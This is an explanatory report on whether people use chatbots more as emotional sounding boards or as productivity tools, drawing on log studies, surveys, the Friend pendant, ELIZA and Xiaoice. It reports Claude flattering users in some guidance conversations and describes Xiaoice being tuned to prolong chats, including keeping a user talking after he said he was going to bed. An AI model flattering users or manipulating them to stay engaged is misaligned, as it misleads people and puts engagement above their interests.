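# Chatbots as emotional sounding boards and as productivity tools: how people use conversational AI

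## What counts as using a chatbot as a tool or as a sounding board?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on large language models, systems that learn from huge amounts of text how to produce a fitting reply to almost anything a person types. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022. By July 2025 about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI's economists and the Harvard economist David Deming. Companies sell chatbots mostly as help with tasks like drafting, coding and looking things up. In this report, the productivity framing is the view that a chatbot is mainly a tool for getting tasks done, above all at work.

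Many people also talk to chatbots about their feelings, relationships and decisions, but estimates of how common this is vary widely. Chatterji and colleagues classified only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as being about relationships and personal reflection. *Large Language Models in the UK*, by Enock and Margetts, reports a survey in which 31% of regular users in Britain said they turned to chatbots for personal and emotional support, and surveys of other groups have found rates of about a quarter to a third. These results are compatible because the first counts messages while the others count people, and because the researchers defined "personal" or "emotional" differently.

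### Kinds of personal use

Emotional use means talking to a chatbot about one's feelings, troubles or relationships, or talking to it for comfort or company. A man who tells a chatbot that he misses his father and cannot sleep is using it this way, whether or not he asks a question.

A sounding board is a listener with whom someone talks through a feeling or a decision, without necessarily wanting a finished product. For example, a teacher thinking of going part-time might give a chatbot the case for and against, answer a few of its questions, and make up her mind without the chatbot producing a document. Enock and Margetts come close to this sense in the British survey, which gave "talking through problems" and asking for help with decisions as examples of personal and emotional support.

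Personal guidance means asking what one should do in one's own life, as in "Should I take the cheaper flat if it adds an hour to my commute?" This definition is close to the one in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic left out requests for facts or general opinions, so asking about a drug's side effects would not count, but asking whether to stop taking it would. Guidance may or may not be emotional. Health and careers each made up about a quarter of the guidance conversations Anthropic found, while relationships made up only 12%.

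Companionship use is narrower than emotional use. It means treating the chatbot as a friend, a partner or regular company. An example is a widower who wishes the same chatbot good morning each day and tells it what he plans to cook. Only some researchers separate the two uses. Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, asked about emotional support and companionship separately, and fewer people reported companionship. But the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), at Elon University in North Carolina, used the term "AI companion users" for everyone who had used a chatbot for social, emotional or personal purposes. Elon University's *Elon research on Americans’ use of AI companions* shows that this group includes people who wanted entertainment or relationship advice. Many of them would not count as companionship users here.

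In role-play, the chatbot takes on a character or acts out a scene with the user. A student might have it play a ship's captain facing a mutiny. Role-play is hard to classify because it can be a game, a rehearsal for a difficult conversation or a romance. In OpenAI's published sorting instructions, the sample messages for "games and role play" include a request to run a fantasy adventure and "I want you to be my AI girlfriend." A message like the second therefore falls outside the 1.9%, although most people would call it companionship.

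Conversations often belong to several of these kinds at once. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) describes how a conversation about trouble at work can move from handling a colleague to getting promoted to signs of serious burnout. Human raters struggled to agree on a single topic for such conversations, so Anthropic allowed several labels per conversation, whereas OpenAI's method allows exactly one per message.

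### Work or private, practical or emotional

People often treat "work" as the opposite of "emotional", but whether a message belongs to someone's job and whether it concerns their feelings are separate questions. Every combination occurs:

| | Practical | Emotional |
|---|---|---|
| **Work** | A bookkeeper asks for a spreadsheet formula that adds up unpaid invoices | A clerk describes the dread of tomorrow's meeting with the manager |
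| **Private** | A parent asks for a recipe that uses up half a cabbage | A student talks through a break-up |

A message can be unrelated to work without being emotional. OpenAI's instructions to the model that separates work messages from the rest give "does ice reduce pimples?" as a sample non-work message, which is private but practical. The sample work message asks for a rewrite of a complaint to HR, and the person who wrote that complaint may well have been upset. Chatterji and colleagues found that non-work messages grew from 53% to more than 70% of ChatGPT use, but nearly 80% of all conversations fell under practical guidance, seeking information or writing. Most non-work messages are therefore closer to the recipe example in the table than to the break-up example.

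The productivity framing combines two ideas, that chatbots are tools and that they are mainly for work. If people switch from asking chatbots for spreadsheet formulas to asking for recipes, the second idea weakens but the first does not, so a claim that the framing is fading would be only partly right.

The subject of a conversation doesn't settle what the person wants from it either. In Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), some of the conversations about counselling came from people drafting clinical documents, which is a work task. Requests for information can also be emotionally important. When Anthropic had its model flag every conversation that seemed emotionally important to the user, 14% of those flagged fell outside the study's categories of emotional use, and many of these were requests for medical information. Someone who asks what a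 scan result means may be frightened and still want only the facts.

OpenAI also sorts messages by what the user wants. "Asking" messages seek information or advice, "doing" messages request output such as an email or code, and "expressing" messages do neither. *How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI's summary of the 2025 study, puts expressing at 11% of use. That figure is not the share of emotional messages, because expressing includes plain greetings and can leave out requests for advice about personal problems. One of OpenAI's own sample messages about relationships, "My wife is mad at me, and I don't know what to do", reads most naturally as a request for advice, and so as asking.

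### Assistants and companion products

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot are general-purpose assistants, which are chatbots offered for any task. Companion products, such as Replika and Character.AI, are chatbots designed and sold for companionship or role-play. Replika's users can give their chatbot a face and a name, choose whether it is a friend or a romantic partner, and talk to it by voice. The chatbot also keeps a memory of earlier conversations.

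The distinction describes products, but people do not always use a product as its maker intended. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika and interviewed 30. Participants generally used ChatGPT more for practical purposes and Replika more for social ones, but some confided in ChatGPT and some used Replika as a writing assistant. The study is good evidence that these uses overlap, but because everyone in the survey spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot, it is poor evidence of how often they overlap among ordinary users.

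A chatbot's design affects what researchers find about its use. Romantic and sexual role-play made up less than 0.1% of Claude conversations, which Anthropic attributes partly to training Claude to discourage such role-play. This figure can't be generalized to all chatbots, and Anthropic warns that products built for companionship or role-play may show very different patterns.

### Counting messages and counting people

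The evidence comes mainly from log studies and surveys. In a log study, researchers sort real conversations by topic or purpose, usually with a language model, and report share of use, the percentage of messages or conversations of a given kind. In a survey, researchers ask people what they do and normally report reach, the percentage of people who have ever, or recently, used a chatbot in a given way.

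The share of people who use a chatbot as a sounding board (its reach) can be much larger than the share of messages used that way. Suppose that 100 people each send a chatbot 100 messages in a month, and that 30 of them each use six of those messages to discuss something that is troubling them. Reach is then 30%, while the share of use is 180 messages out of 10,000, or 1.8%, and both figures are correct. People who use chatbots heavily for work or study lower the share further, even if their private conversations stay the same, because every extra request adds to the total.

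Reach depends on the period and population measured. In a British survey reported by the AI Security Institute, a government research body, in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, 33% of people had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. The percentage will also normally be higher among regular chatbot users than among all adults. Share of use depends on the unit counted. OpenAI counts messages and Anthropic counts conversations, so one long talk about a divorce might add forty to OpenAI's count and one to Anthropic's.

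Company records and surveys also have different limitations. Company records show what people typed, including things they might not admit to an interviewer, but not why they typed it or what they did next. They also cover only one company's product, and often only part of it. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which continues the ChatGPT study with figures up to September 2026, leaves out the accounts that organisations run for their staff, so OpenAI says it probably understates business use. Survey respondents can report on every chatbot they use and what they wanted from it, but they have to rely on memory and on their own idea of what "emotional support" means.

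### How a model sorts conversations without a person reading them

In the ChatGPT research, a program draws a sample of messages and removes names and other identifying details. It then passes each message to a language model, along with earlier messages from the same conversation and a set of written instructions. In one instruction, OpenAI asks whether the message seems likely to be part of someone's work and allows only 1 or 0 as an answer. In another, it lists 24 possible topic labels, with sample messages for nearly all of them, and tells the model to return only one label. A program adds up the labels, and the researchers work from the totals. OpenAI bases its published monthly figures on 100,000 messages a month and adds a little random noise to the counts, which makes it very hard to learn anything about a particular message from them.

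In the samples, "Im feeling worried" goes under relationships and personal reflection, a request for tips on reducing stress goes under health and self-care, and a request for an apology email to one's boss goes under personal writing. A person having a bad week at work could send all three, but only the first would count towards the 1.9%.

Anthropic estimated emotional use differently. Its model first excluded conversations whose main purpose was to produce content, such as blog posts or stories, because the company regarded this as using Claude as a tool. The model then checked each remaining conversation against written definitions of counselling, coaching, interpersonal advice, companionship, and romantic and sexual role-play.

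To see what people talked about within those categories, Anthropic used a tool called Clio, which needs no predefined list of topics. A model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out personal details. *Clio* (2024) explains that software then turns each description into a string of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard statistical method groups similar embeddings into clusters, and a model gives each cluster a title and a summary, again without private information. Grouping the clusters under broader headings leaves few enough for a researcher to browse.

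People do read some conversations to check the sorting. The ChatGPT researchers compared their model's labels with human judgements on a public collection of chats, and Anthropic had three raters label 100 conversations that users had agreed to share. The raters and the model agreed on the type of emotional conversation 84% of the time, the lowest rate of anything the company tested. That is respectable for such blurry categories, but it leaves room for error in the headline figures because emotional conversations are rare. If about 3% of conversations are emotional and the model wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the estimate rises by almost a third. Readers should therefore give little weight to small differences between log studies, though errors of this size could not raise an estimate from 2% to 30%.

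### Why the balance matters

Some writers predict that people will come to see chatbots less as tools for tasks and more as something to talk to. If they are right, developers will have to design a chatbot's character, including its warmth and its willingness to disagree, for worried or lonely people as much as for busy ones.

In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic found that Claude flattered users or agreed with them too readily in 9% of guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships, where users gave only one side of the story and pushed back more often. The company wrote artificial relationship scenarios based on these failures and trained its next models on them. Claude Opus 4.7 made these mistakes in relationship conversations half as often as the previous version, although Anthropic cannot say how much of the improvement came from the new scenarios.

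## Who predicts that the productivity framing will pass, and on what grounds?

"Productivity is over, no one cares," Avi Schiffmann told Wired in July 2024. His company, Friend, sells a pendant containing a microphone linked to a chatbot. Siegler quotes the interview at length in *AI Friend or AI Friendo?*. Investors, executives and essayists have made related claims, though few go as far.

### Schiffmann's case

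Schiffmann's first prototype, Tab, was a productivity device for keeping track of his work and personal tasks, but he grew frustrated with a device meant to do everything. In January 2024, alone in a Tokyo hotel, he realised he wanted it to feel like a companion travelling with him. His launch post for the new product opened with the line "Friend is an expression of how lonely I've felt", according to Dezeen's *Friend AI necklace*.

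Part of Avi Schiffmann's argument is commercial. He told Wired that nobody would beat Apple, OpenAI and the other companies building "Jarvis", the AI butler from the Iron Man films. TBPN Digest's *Avi Schiffmann on Friend* (2025) summarises a later interview in which he argued that the big platforms would make assistants a commodity, while no company yet dominated the market for companionship. This is advice about what a small company should sell, but it doesn't show that the public has lost interest in productivity. He even assumes that assistants will be popular enough for the largest firms to compete over them.

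The rest of his argument is about what people need. "The most important things in your life really are people," he told Wired, and he thinks an AI can fill some of their roles. He told Roytburg (2024), in *Meet the Harvard dropout who made an AI necklace*, that the world is becoming lonelier and less religious, and that products like his will stand in for a therapist, a priest, a parent or a friend. He also said that the replies sometimes matter less than being able to "yap" to something that understands, which is close to what this report calls a sounding board.

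### Investors, executives and essayists

Bryan Kim, an investor at the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), predicted in December 2025 that major consumer AI products would move "from productivity to connectivity" in 2026. Kim calls today's products "help me" products because they help people do work. Kim expects a shift to "see me" products, which would learn from a person's photos, messages and routines, and help that person understand themselves and build stronger relationships. Kim conceded that this is hard and that many social AI products have failed.

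The forecast appeared in a16z's *Big Ideas 2026* (2025), part of a yearly series in which the firm's investors each name an idea they expect technology companies to work on. a16z invests in start-ups, so it stands to gain if founders and other investors take up the ideas it promotes. Kim's forecast is about what companies will offer, which may differ from how people use it. "Connectivity" is also broader than emotional use. An app that detected that its user had not written to a sister for months would fit Kim's description even if the user never confided in it.

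AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* (2025) describes an interview in which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that the average American has fewer than three friends and that people want more connection than they have. He thinks AI friends and AI therapists can help fill the gap. Eugenia Kuyda, then chief executive of Replika, has said that AI companions can make people happier. Both were promoting their own products, and neither statement implies that people will stop seeing chatbots as tools.

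Essayists hold views closer to Schiffmann's. In Six Pixels' *The Most Human Thing About Artificial Intelligence*, Mitch Joel writes that businesses talk about productivity while people use AI "for confidence". Joel's examples include drafting an uncomfortable email, rehearsing a conversation and getting past a blank page. A manager could count all three as productivity gains, so Joel is partly relabeling practical use as emotional.

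### Four separate arguments

Some of these writers base their prediction on the form of the technology. They argue that a program that answers in ordinary language, at any hour and without seeming to judge, encourages people to talk to it, and that using it for spreadsheets is a habit carried over from older software. Joel sees the wish for "someone (or something) to talk to" as one of the strongest signals in the market, and the Oxford researcher Madeline Reinecke told AI Frontiers that people have deep, evolved tendencies to treat AI as human. But a conversational form does not determine what people will talk about, since they talk to bank clerks and mechanics every day without confiding in them.

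A different argument is based on demand from lonely people. AI Frontiers cites University of Rochester research showing that Americans' time alone rose from 4.75 hours a day in 2003 to 5.5 hours in 2020, while time with friends fell from an hour to 20 minutes. The pandemic may explain part of that change, since the series ends in 2020. Even if the trend is real, it only gives people a reason to try a chatbot for company. They may not find it satisfying, and they have no reason to stop using it for practical tasks.

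Work may also move out of the chat window. Marc Andrusko, another a16z investor, predicted "the death of the prompt box for mainstream users" in 2026. He expects software to watch what people are doing and propose the next step without being asked, for example by drafting a follow-up email when a sales call ends. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, could have a similar effect. Andrusko says nothing about emotional use, but moving work out of chat would raise the personal share of the messages that remain. Suppose someone sends a chatbot 100 work messages and 5 personal ones a month, and agents then take over 60 of the work requests. The personal share rises from about 5% to 11%, although this person confides no more than before and relies on AI for work as much as ever. The argument therefore supports a change in what people use chatbots for, but not a decline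 in AI as a productivity tool.

Finally, Schiffmann and Kim both argue that personal products retain users better. Someone who has spent months telling one chatbot about a divorce would have to start again with another, whereas any of several assistants can supply a spreadsheet formula. Kim writes that "see me" products generally have this advantage because people return to them daily, though people will pay less for them than for help with a specific job. Schiffmann has claimed that the median Friend user sends the pendant 238 messages a day, but few people owned one when he said this, and early buyers were probably unusually keen to talk to it. Productivity tools may also be hard to leave once they know someone's projects, files and preferences.

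### The Harvard Business Review rankings

Supporters of the prediction most often quote Marc Zao-Sanders's yearly ranking of uses of generative AI in the Harvard Business Review. "Therapy and companionship" came second in 2024 and first in 2025. Punya Mishra's *Artificial Intimacy* (2025) calls this a clear shift from seeing AI as a technical tool to seeing it as an emotional companion. IP CloseUp's *Harvard Business Review Research Finds the Top Use of Gen A.I* (2025) lists the leading uses for both years. Joel reports that therapy and companionship came first again in the third edition, which Gavett announced in June 2026 in *New Data on How We’re Really Using AI*.

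| Rank | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generating ideas | Therapy and companionship | Therapy and companionship |
| 2 | Therapy and companionship | Organising life | Troubleshooting |
| 3 | Specific search | Finding purpose | Fun and nonsense |

Zao-Sanders compiled the 2025 list from a year of posts on Reddit and Quora, along with articles, in which people described how they used AI. This is a reasonable way to find uses, including ones a survey designer might not think to ask about. It cannot measure how common each use is, because people are more likely to post about some uses than others.

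Suppose that in one week 1,000 people ask a chatbot to convert a recipe to metric and 50 talk to one about a break-up. If one person from the first group and ten from the second write about it online, there will be ten times as many posts about break-ups as about recipes, although the recipe use is twenty times as common. People who post on Reddit may also differ from other chatbot users, and nobody knows how many users there are who don't post for each one who does.

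The order also depends on how the compiler divides the uses. The 2024 and 2025 lists have separate entries for editing text, generating code and generating ideas, but a single entry for therapy and companionship. If work is split into enough entries, a fairly rare use can rank first, and the ranking doesn't show whether that use accounts for 3% of the total or 40%.

Comparisons between years are even less reliable. New Savanna's *Therapy/Companionship is currently the top use of generative AI* (2025) quotes the introduction to Zao-Sanders's 2025 report, where he described the method as largely consistent with the year before but the dataset as "broader and deeper". A change in rank could therefore come from the choice of posts. "Fun and nonsense" was sixth in 2024, missed the top six in 2025 and came third in 2026. It seems unlikely that this kind of use fell and rose that much in two years.

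Some who quote the ranking admit its weakness. The analyst Brian Solis (2025) discusses the results "at a human level" but calls the method subjective and does not accept the findings as accurate. The rankings are good evidence that therapy and companionship interest people who write about AI, but they provide almost no evidence of how much AI use involves either.

### Practical help, or both in one product

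Opponents of the prediction argue that chatbots are valuable for their practical help, including help with decisions. Chatterji and colleagues studied ChatGPT and concluded that it creates economic value through decision support, especially in jobs that depend on knowledge. An essay on AI apps from a16z itself supports a similar view. Its author describes language models as "thinking partners" and expects the successors of today's productivity tools to focus on exploration, because models are getting better at building things but are still poor at deciding what to build.

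On this view, talking things through is a kind of productivity. A shop owner who spends an hour discussing with a chatbot whether to open on Sundays is using it as a sounding board, but for work and perhaps without much emotion. If such conversations become more common, people may still think of chatbots as tools, but no longer as machines for producing documents.

Others expect one product to serve both purposes. Bloomberg reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's first device would be a screenless speaker that anticipates its owner's needs and acts as a humanlike companion, according to PYMNTS's *Friend’s Talking Pendant Gives OpenAI’s Screenless Future a Voice* (2026). Mirchandani (2026), in *OpenAI’s first hardware product sounds more like a companion than a speaker*, describes the same device as combining ChatGPT with sensors and an assistant that acts without being asked. Meta calls its AI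 app an assistant, though Zuckerberg talks about AI friends. Kuyda started with a companion product but wants companions to give advice and help users meet other people.

This view fits what Manoli and colleagues found, that heavy users already mix the two roles. But it conflicts with Schiffmann's commercial argument, because the large firms he expected to win the assistant market would then compete to provide companionship too.

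### What happened to Friend

In January 2025, Friend delayed its pendant and closed an early web chatbot. Schiffmann explained that "digital chatbots and embodied companions" do not mix, although he said "millions" had tried the chatbot (EMARKETER, *Friend delays flagship wearable shifts focus away from web chatbots*, 2025). The pendant shipped later that year for $129.

Friend then spent $1 million on about 11,000 advertisements in the New York subway, with slogans such as "I'll never bail on dinner plans." People covered many of them with graffiti. Roytburg (2025) reported in *People destroyed the 'friend.com' AI necklace ads with graffiti* that by October 2025 the company had sold about 3,000 pendants and shipped 1,000, earning roughly $348,000 in revenue. The subway campaign and the friend.com web address, for which Schiffmann paid $1.8 million, together cost about eight times that revenue.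 Only 434 people had activated a pendant by late September, according to Gizmodo's *Embattled AI Startup 'Friend' Pivots to Website*, and activating one took a single message.

Schiffmann had once used a break-up to illustrate the pendant's appeal, saying that no price would be too high at that moment for the chance to talk to a friend who had been there. Fortune (2025) published an account by a reporter whose partner ended their relationship during a call while she was wearing the pendant. It had picked up only "fragments" of the call, and when she asked for advice, it asked her to explain what had happened. This is one person's experience, but the early product failed in the situation its founder had used to promote it.

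After the subway campaign, Friend went back to offering a chatbot on the web, this time free. Schiffmann said it had gained 200,000 users, but he counted anyone who had sent even just "Hi".

Friend relaunched its pendant on 30 July 2026 as Friend 2.0, with a speaker so it can reply aloud. It costs $249, up from $129 for the previous version and $99 for the first pre-orders (The Gadgeteer, *Friend AI Pendant Gets a Voice, and the Price Jumps to $249*, 2026). Each pendant has a voice and personality that the owner cannot change. *Friend Is Back With a New AI Pendant* (Wright, 2026) describes an advertisement in which a young woman tells her pendant about her feelings for another woman and a man admits to doubts about his film career. Friend also promises never to issue an update meant to erase a companion's identity, but the pendant keeps its memories of the owner for only 30 days unless the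 owner pays $9.99 a month (Popa, *Friend’s AI pendant returns with a speaker, at double the price*, 2026).

Friend's poor sales are weak evidence against the wider prediction. Buyers had to accept an unfamiliar gadget with an always-on microphone, and pay for it when they could have used a free app. Humane's AI Pin and Rabbit's R1, which were sold mainly as assistants, also failed, so the problem may be AI gadgets more than companionship.

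### The prediction as four testable claims

"Productivity is over" is too vague to check. It could mean that people already confide in chatbots more than they work with them, or only that they will one day. Four narrower claims cover what Schiffmann, Kim and the essayists seem to have in mind, and some could be true while others are false:

1. Emotional use is already the larger use. More messages or conversations are about feelings, relationships or company than about getting tasks done.
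2. The share of emotional use is growing. Its percentage rises over time when researchers measure the same product or population in the same way.
3. Emotional use binds people more strongly. Those who confide in a chatbot return more often, stay longer or switch less readily than those who use one for tasks.
4. Work use is shrinking. In the strong version, people send chatbots fewer work messages than before. In the weak version, work messages only make up a smaller part of a growing total.

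## What did ELIZA, Xiaoice and other early chatbots show?

The early history of chatbots does not fit neatly with the prediction that people will move from using them as tools to confiding in them, which implies that tool use came first. ELIZA, the first widely known chatbot, imitated a psychotherapist in 1966, and by the following year a version of it was doing geometry. In the 2010s Microsoft ran Cortana as an assistant and Xiaoice as a companion at the same time.

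### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote ELIZA for a large computer that many people shared. A user typed a sentence on an electric typewriter connected to the computer, and the same typewriter printed the reply. ELIZA drew its replies from a separate file called a script. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly restates a patient's remarks as questions.

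In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) illustrated the program's method with the sentence "It seems that you hate me." The program scans the sentence for keywords, finds "you", and tries the patterns that the script lists under that keyword. One pattern matches any sentence in which "me" comes somewhere after "you", and it splits this sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The pattern's rule drops the first part and inserts the third into a stock phrase, which gives "What makes you think I hate you". The program would treat "you envy me" the same way, because it holds no information about what either verb means.

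When a sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA prints a remark that would fit almost anything or returns to something the user typed earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user says that her boyfriend made her come here, and ELIZA swaps the pronouns to print "Your boyfriend made you come here." Much later she types "Bullies", and ELIZA prints a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend. This seemingly perceptive question reuses her earlier statement because ELIZA found no keyword in "Bullies".

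Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a therapist because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum thought that ELIZA's users made the same assumption and so continued to feel heard.

Weizenbaum's best-known evidence is a story about his secretary, which he told in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967). She had watched him work on ELIZA for a long time and knew she was talking to a machine. One day she asked to try it, and after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room.

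Weizenbaum's 1967 paper describes only this one request for privacy, although IEEE Spectrum titled its article *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. He did not report what his secretary typed. He also told new users to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist and never to step out of that role, so those who typed about unhappy families may only have been following instructions. The anecdote is good evidence that someone can want privacy with a program she knows is a machine, but it does not show how many people would.

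ELIZA also had practical uses from early on. The 1967 version could do calculations, and Edwin Taylor of MIT wrote a physics script that quizzed students on how to synchronise clocks in New York and San Francisco. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025), who found the original code in MIT's archives in 2021, list other scripts for mathematics tutoring and psychiatric research, and say that MIT and Harvard used later versions of ELIZA for teaching.

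ELIZA's therapist persona became famous partly by accident. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Bernie Cosell wrote a copy of the program from the published article and its therapist script. His copy spread over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, where Weizenbaum's own version was not available.

The scripts also had different aims. Weizenbaum wrote that a principal aim of DOCTOR was to keep the conversation going, even if that meant hiding the program's misunderstandings. He designed the calculating script to reveal misunderstandings. When a user asked for the area of a ball, the script first checked whether the ball was a circle or a sphere. The developers of Cortana and Xiaoice faced the same choice between finishing a task and prolonging a conversation.

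### What people asked of Siri, Alexa and Cortana

Apple introduced the voice assistant Siri in 2011, and Microsoft's Cortana and Amazon's Alexa followed in 2014. Researchers who studied records of such assistants found mostly short, practical requests.

Tawfiq Ammari and colleagues collected about 259,000 commands from 170 owners of Alexa or Google Home speakers for *Music, Search, and IoT* (2019). The three largest categories on both products were playing music, searching for information and controlling devices such as lights, according to Mozilla, which took part in the research. People also asked for jokes, weather reports and timers.

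Cortana's records show that these exchanges were brief. *Identifying User Sessions in Interactions with Intelligent Digital Assistants* (Mehrotra, El Kholy and colleagues, 2017) covers two weeks of use on Windows 10 computers in June 2016, when 3.6 million users started 21 million interactions, or about six each.

The researchers wanted to know how long a pause has to be before the next request counts as a new session. Pauses tend to be either short, when someone is still busy with the same thing, or long, when they have left and come back. The researchers fitted one curve to each group and used the point where the curves cross as the cutoff. It was about 24 minutes for Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and about two minutes for its assistant, Cortana. They attributed the difference to most people using assistants for reminders, alarms and other small tasks.

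A later study of Google Assistant found much the same. Trippas, Gallagher and Mackenzie (2024), in *Re-evaluating the Command-and-Control Paradigm in Conversational Search Interactions*, gathered nearly 628,000 interactions from 173 people over more than two years. More than 60% were simple commands that took a single turn. Sessions averaged about two interactions, and 55% contained only one.

These studies probably miss some personal use. The Alexa and Google Home owners removed personal information before handing over their records, and the Google Assistant users could leave out any entry. Many of the smart speakers were also in living rooms and kitchens, where other people could overhear. Some factual questions may have been personal too, such as one in the Google Assistant records about what autistic traits are.

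A more basic problem is that these assistants could not hold much of a conversation. In 2016, someone who told a smart speaker about a bad day had little reason to try again, so the records reflect what the products could do more than what people wanted to talk about.

Cortana's role narrowed over time. Digital Trends' *Cortana has answered 6 billion voice queries since Windows 10 launch* describes an assistant with a large general audience. By 2020, Microsoft's website called Cortana a "personal productivity assistant", according to a columnist for Information Today. It helped people schedule meetings, join video calls and look up colleagues. Microsoft was by then withdrawing the phone app. It retired the Windows app in 2023 and promoted Copilot instead. Copilot is also sold largely for work, so Cortana's end is poor evidence that people had tired of productivity tools.

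### Xiaoice as a series of decisions

Microsoft launched Xiaoice ("Little Ice") in China in May 2014. People could message the chatbot inside apps they already used, such as WeChat and Weibo. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018), Zhou, Li and two colleagues, all at Microsoft, describe how it worked and say their main goal was to build a companion with which people would form long-term emotional connections.

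They treated a chat as a Markov decision process, which is a mathematical way of describing a series of choices. It has three main ingredients:

- The state is what the system knows at that moment. For Xiaoice, this meant the messages so far in the session, together with estimates of the user's mood, interests and intentions.
- The action is what the system does next, such as sending a particular reply.
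- The reward is a number that measures how well things are going. Xiaoice earned more of it the longer people kept talking.

"Markov" means that the state contains everything the next choice depends on. The aim is to find a policy, a rule for choosing an action in every state, that earns the most reward over time. The best policy may not pick the reply that seems best at that moment. If a user mentions a singing competition at work, "Good luck!" is a good answer but may end the conversation, whereas asking what the user plans to sing will probably bring another message.

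Xiaoice made these choices at two levels. A top-level manager picked a skill, a part of the program for one kind of conversation, and the skill then picked the replies. Ordinary text went to Core Chat, the skill for open conversation. Photographs went to a skill that commented on pictures, forecast requests went to the weather skill, and a message that seemed extremely unhappy could start a comforting skill. If several skills fitted, the manager chose based on the system's confidence in each, their set priorities and the conversation so far. It tended to let a skill finish, because frequent switching made the chat disjointed.

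In one published conversation, a man says he is nervous about singing for his company. Xiaoice reassures him, moves on to a favourite singer, plays him a song and offers to tell him when concert tickets go on sale. It uses four skills in that conversation, two for talking and two for tasks.

The developers used the mathematics mainly as a guide and did not calculate the best policy. They combined hand-written rules with trained models, tested changes on users and kept those that improved the results. They acknowledge that nobody had yet shown that a single unified system would work better.

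### Mood, persona and the choice of reply

Before Xiaoice replied, its "empathetic computing" module filled in missing context in the user's message. If someone wrote "I don't like him" while discussing a singer, the module replaced "him" with the singer's name. It then estimated the topic, the user's opinion of it, their intention (such as greeting or requesting) and their mood, and added what the system had stored about them. One user's profile describes a quiet, serious 25-year-old salesman who likes music.

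The module also described the reply the system should look for, including its mood and its fit with Xiaoice's persona. In China the persona was a reliable, affectionate and funny 18-year-old girl. The developers had analysed the conversations of millions of people and excluded those who swore, bullied or made inappropriate requests. Most of the remaining "desired" users were young women, so the developers modelled the persona on them. They designed other personas for other countries.

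Xiaoice drew possible replies from three sources. It searched a huge collection of past exchanges for messages similar to the user's and took up to 400 of the replies to those messages. A neural network trained on such exchanges wrote up to 20 new replies. A second search found up to 400 sentences from lectures and news articles. By 2018, 70% of Xiaoice's replies came from its own earlier conversations, so it often comforted people with replies it had already given to others.

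A ranking program scored the candidate replies on how well they fitted the latest message, the whole conversation and the persona. Xiaoice picked at random from those above a threshold, so the same question could get different answers. If no candidate was good enough, it used a line its developers had written, such as "Hmmm, difficult to say. What do you think?" ELIZA had also used all-purpose remarks when it had no better reply.

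The ranking program learned from example replies that people had scored from 0 to 2. A 0 meant the reply would probably end the conversation, a 1 meant it would keep the conversation going, and a 2 meant it was empathetic and would drive the conversation forward. For the message "I have a pain in my stomach", asking whether the user had been drinking hot water scored 1, while "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself" scored 2. The second reply is warmer and more likely to lead to a long chat, but someone with a stomach ache may be better off with the first.

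Human judges rated replies from a version that combined stored and newly written answers. They gave 32% of the replies a 2 and 23% a 0, meaning the reply was irrelevant or unfeeling. People carried on talking despite such replies. Like ELIZA's users, they may have read more into the replies than was there.

### Conversation-turns per session

The developers judged Xiaoice mainly by conversation-turns per session (CPS), the average number of turns in a session, where a turn is one message from the user and one from the chatbot. If someone has three sessions of 4, 10 and 31 turns, the total is 45 turns and the CPS is 15.

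For a task, a high CPS is usually a bad sign. An assistant that asks about the day, the sound and the volume before setting an alarm has a CPS of 4 and is worse at its job than one that sets the alarm after a single request. For someone who wants company, a longer conversation may be what they came for. But CPS can be the same for a user who is comforted, one who is bored and one who keeps explaining a problem that the chatbot has failed to understand.

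Zhou and colleagues saw some of these dangers. A chatbot can easily lengthen a conversation by repeating "I don't understand, what do you mean?", but people soon stop using a chatbot that does this. They therefore averaged CPS over one to six months and tracked the number of users. They added task skills even though these shorten some conversations, because they believed a useful companion would earn more trust.

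The target still affected how Xiaoice behaved. One component, the topic manager, checked for signs of boredom, such as "OK" or "I see", and suggested a new topic. It raised the CPS of open chat by 0.5 in a one-month test. The developers illustrate it with the nervous singer, who had typed "Ah! Boring" and then said he was going to bed. Xiaoice kept him talking by bringing up a song, which they present as a success.

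CPS also doesn't measure how often people return. Someone who talks for 40 turns and never comes back raises the average more than someone who exchanges five messages every morning for a year. Supporting the claim that emotional use makes people more attached to a chatbot would require evidence on who returns and who leaves, which the developers did not publish.

### The developers' figures

| Version | CPS | Users |
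|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | 5 | 2.9 million |
| July 2014 | 7 | 5 million |
| August 2015 | 19 | 20 million |
| August 2016 | 23 | 150 million |
| August 2017 | 23 | 500 million |
| July 2018 | 23 | 660 million |

All of these figures come from Xiaoice's developers, who compare its CPS of 23 with 1 to 3 for digital assistants and 9 for conversations between people. The figure for assistants fits the average of about two interactions per session in the Google Assistant study. The figure for people comes from a user study that the developers ran but do not describe, and it would depend heavily on who was talking and where.

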